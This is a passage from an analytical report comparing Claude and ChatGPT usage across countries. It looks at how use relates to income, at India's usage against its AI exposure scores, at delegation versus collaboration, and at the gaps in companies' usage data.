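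4. **Purpose.** Claude decides whether the chat is for work, coursework or personal use.
5. **Delegation or collaboration.** A chat counts as delegation if the user hands over a task and at most sends back corrections. It counts as collaboration if the user works on the task together with Claude, asks for an explanation or wants feedback on their own work.

Anthropic calls delegation "automation" and collaboration "augmentation". It uses these words to describe how people used a chatbot, whereas the ILO uses them to describe what AI could do to a job.

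Use per person is a ratio:

usage index(c) = country c's share of Claude chats ÷ its share of the working-age population

An index value of 1 means that a country's share of Claude chats equals its share of the working-age population in the countries compared. In August 2025, India had 7.2% of the chats but about 27% of that population, so its index was 0.27.

In August 2026, OpenAI published *From asking to doing* (2026) and its first country-by-country data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. A model labels each message as "asking", "doing" or "expressing". For use per person, OpenAI gives only each country's rank, and it divides by the whole population, not just people of working age, so a country with many children ranks lower than it would on Anthropic's measure.

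### Use rises with income

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) used a million chats from 4 to 11 August 2025. It found that a country with 1% more GDP per working-age person had about 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its use. Income accounted for 71% of the variation in use between countries. The rate at which use rose with income was almost the same in the November data. Some countries were exceptions, such as Kuwait, which is rich but was in the bottom quarter for use per person.

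Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use in February 2026, up from 45%. OpenAI describes the gap as closing, and its *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. In the second quarter of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the ranking.

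Growth rates and ranks don't show how far apart countries are. Suppose the share of adults who use a chatbot grows from 1% to 4% in a poor country and from 20% to 35% in a rich one. The share grows by 300% in the poor country and 75% in the rich one, but the gap widens from 19 percentage points to 31. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* has the same limitation, because it measures each group of countries against its own starting level in July 2023. Ranks and growth rates therefore can't establish whether ChatGPT is spreading more evenly than Claude, though it may be.

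### Coding, coursework and work

Software tasks are the most common use of Claude almost everywhere. They made up 45.2% of Indian use in November 2025, the highest share of any country, followed by Viet Nam at 42.1% and Egypt at 39.2%. The global share was about a third.

In a regression by Appel and colleagues, Claude use per person explained less than 1% of the variation across countries in the share of computing tasks, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The result hardly supports a general rule that countries with little Claude use concentrate on coding, as the paper describes them. India's share of computing tasks probably reflects its large software industry more than its low income.

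The use of AI for coursework is more clearly linked to income. In the January report, it was most common in the poorest countries, and Indonesia had the highest share. Work and personal use were more common in richer countries, although India is an exception for work, as this table shows.

| Share of use, % | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: work | 51.3 | 46 |
| Claude: coursework | 20.9 | 19.3 |
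| Claude: personal | 27.8 | 34.7 |
| ChatGPT: work | about 35 | about 30 |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026), which covers 58,098 Indian chats. The ChatGPT figures come from IANS's *India leads global ChatGPT use for coding, data analysis*. Anthropic's brief presents India's high share of work use as typical of poorer countries, which contradicts the January report.

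Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How People Use ChatGPT* that more than 70% of ChatGPT use was unrelated to work by mid-2025. Students also affect the figures a good deal. People aged 18 to 24 send just under half of India's ChatGPT messages, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude chats in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. A country's profile can therefore depend on which week Anthropic sampled.

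### India's use against its exposure scores

The next table sets the average AIOE scores from Demombynes and colleagues beside Claude use in August 2025.

| Country | Average exposure, 0 to 100 | Claude usage index |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 62 | 3.62 |
| Mongolia | 54 | 0.36 or less |
| Indonesia | 45 | 0.36 |
| India | 43 | 0.27 |

The United States, Indonesia and India rank in the same order in both columns, but the columns show very different gaps between them. Under the IMF's categories, about 60% of American workers and 26% of Indian workers are in highly exposed jobs, a ratio of 2.3. Americans used Claude about 13 times as much per person as Indians did. A smaller share of working-age Indians have jobs, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

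The exposure scores greatly overstate how much Indians use AI now, relative to Americans, though low use doesn't prove the scores wrong. National income is a better guide, since India's use is about what its income would predict. Exposure is also a poor guide to use in Mongolia, which scores nine points above Indonesia although its use of Claude is no higher. Mongolia's usage figure may rest on a small number of chats, however.

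India's position has barely changed since. It ranked 101st of 116 countries in Claude use per person in November 2025, and 98th with an index of 0.28 in the March 2026 release, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026).

AI use also varies widely within India. Four states, Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, account for over half of the country's Claude use. *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap* reports that ten cities have around half of India's AI users but less than 10% of its population. By those figures, people in the ten cities are at least nine times as likely to use AI as people elsewhere in India. A payroll clerk in a small town has the same exposure score as one in Bengaluru, but probably uses AI far less.

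Some scores err in the other direction for programmers, rating their exposure too low. The Global Automation Atlas, in which Garg and colleagues found almost no link between single-task scores and Claude use, ranks software developers below truck drivers. The scores for Laos and Viet Nam, built on 2018 ratings, put programming slightly below average. Yet nearly half of India's Claude use is for software, although developers are a small part of its workforce. Indian ChatGPT users also ask almost three times as many coding questions as the global median. Some of this is because programmers have computers and like new tools, and because Claude is known for coding. But such heavy use is hard to reconcile with a below-average score.

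Records of AI use could be misleading about teaching. About 15% of Claude chats worldwide match education tasks, but the ILO index classes primary school teachers as not exposed. Much of this use is students asking for help, which Claude classifies as the work of a tutor or teacher, so it is weak evidence that AI is doing teachers' jobs.

### Who delegates and who collaborates

Worldwide, users delegated tasks to Claude in 45% of chats in November 2025 and collaborated with it in 52%. The delegation share had been 49% in August, but the drop may not be real, because Anthropic had changed the model that classifies the chats. When Appel and colleagues classified the August chats with an older Claude model, the delegation share was 45%.

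Differences between countries are larger. In the November data, people in countries with less use per person, which tend to be poorer, delegated more. Perhaps they simply bring Claude the kinds of task that everyone delegates. To check this, Appel and colleagues calculated how much delegation each country's tasks would lead one to expect:

expected delegation(c) = Σ share(t,c) × delegation rate(t)

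Here share(t,c) is task t's share of country c's chats, and the delegation rate is the worldwide rate for that task. In an invented example, half of a country's chats are about fixing software, which users worldwide delegate 60% of the time, and half are about planning lessons, which they delegate 40% of the time. The country's expected delegation rate is 50%. If its actual rate is 58%, its mix of tasks doesn't explain the eight-point difference.

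The pattern held after this adjustment. For each extra point on the usage index, delegation was about 3.1 percentage points lower. If two countries had the same mix of tasks, delegation would be about ten percentage points higher in one that used Claude as much as India does than in one that used it as much as the United States does.

Appel and colleagues found this somewhat counterintuitive and suggested that culture or economic conditions might play a part, or that early adopters delegate more. The March report makes the last explanation less convincing. People who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated less than newer users, and early adopters still dominate in poorer countries.

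The adjustment may also miss differences within a task. Fixing software can mean correcting one line or rebuilding a whole program, and O\*NET may give both the same label. Cost could also matter, because someone on a free account with a message limit has a reason to ask for the finished product at once rather than work through several drafts. Nobody has tested this with the country data.

### What a conversation shows about a job

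A chat doesn't record what would have happened without it, so the higher rate of delegation in poorer countries doesn't show that AI replaces workers more often there. Suppose a clerk in Nairobi asks Claude to summarise a long report. Her employer may have stopped paying a colleague to write summaries, she may have saved herself an hour, or nobody may have summarised the reports before. Anthropic would count all three cases as delegation.

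Collaborating with AI can also replace people. When a shop owner drafts a lease with Claude, for example, a lawyer may lose a fee. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of its users, 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

Claude classified 84.6% of tasks in India as ones the users could have done without AI, compared with 87.9% worldwide. In the other 15% or so of Indian tasks, AI may have replaced a specialist or made possible a project that nobody would have paid for.

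*Working with AI* (2025) separates the user's goal from the AI's action. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train others to use it. AI helps with the first activity and performs the second. Recording both is more informative than using a single label, but it doesn't show whether an office needs fewer trainers.

The evidence on productivity has a similar gap. The India brief reports a 15-fold speed-up, from 3.8 hours without AI to 14.8 minutes with it. Claude estimated both times from the chats, and nobody timed Indian workers doing the same tasks without AI. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether the worker produced more, earned more or finished early.

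Whether heavy AI use in rich countries will widen global inequality depends on these missing facts. The Financial Times presented the January report as a warning that it might, but the blog post *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objected that the report didn't really support this. Appel and colleagues had written in 2025 that inequality could widen if productivity gains are larger where adoption is higher, but usage data alone can't establish whether they are.

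### What users report about their own work

Anthropic launched its survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude in May and June. Anthropic asked them what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. The average answer was about ten percentage points lower in high-income countries, whereas most exposure scores are higher there.

One possible explanation is that the same job involves simpler tasks in poorer countries, as the skills surveys suggest. Another is that Claude users in poorer countries have different jobs from those in richer ones. About 30% of respondents work in computing and 23% in management, and only 12% are women, so the results are weak evidence about a typical worker in Kenya or India.

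People who delegated the most to AI were the most optimistic about their pay and job security over the next year, which weakens the case for treating delegation as a sign of replacement. But these were expectations, and people who like AI may both delegate more and expect more from it. Respondents in lower-income countries were more worried about job losses.

An independent survey could reach workers who don't use Claude, but none of the surveys in the ILO's 2026 review covers a poorer country. Ordinary labour force surveys in those countries would add a lot by asking whether people used any AI tool at work last week, whose phone they used, which task they used it for, and who did that task before.

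### Work that the records miss

Each company's data covers only its own users, so a trader in Accra who uses the assistant built into WhatsApp appears in neither dataset. Anthropic counts chats, so it includes those of a family sharing one phone and one account, but it can't tell how many people asked the questions.

The country figures also leave out most use by businesses. Anthropic's cover its consumer product, and OpenAI's cover accounts that individuals manage. The Nigerian figures would not include a bank in Lagos that automated its customer service by building Claude into its own software. Firms that use Claude this way delegate tasks to it much more often than consumers do, in about three-quarters of cases in November 2025.

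Records of AI use can also miss effects on workers in other countries, because they show where the user is. The British and American students who replaced Kenyan ghostwriters with ChatGPT would appear as users in Britain and the United States, although the lost work was in Kenya.

Sorting chats by American tasks creates further errors. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* notes that writing, summarising and scheduling occur in many kinds of job, so a task often doesn't identify an occupation. Appel and colleagues also had Claude group requests without using O\*NET, and found, for instance, that translation and language learning were 6.4 times as common in Brazil as worldwide, and legal help five times as common. But to protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group with fewer than 500 chats or 250 accounts. A use that matters only to farmers in Malawi would probably never reach those minimums.
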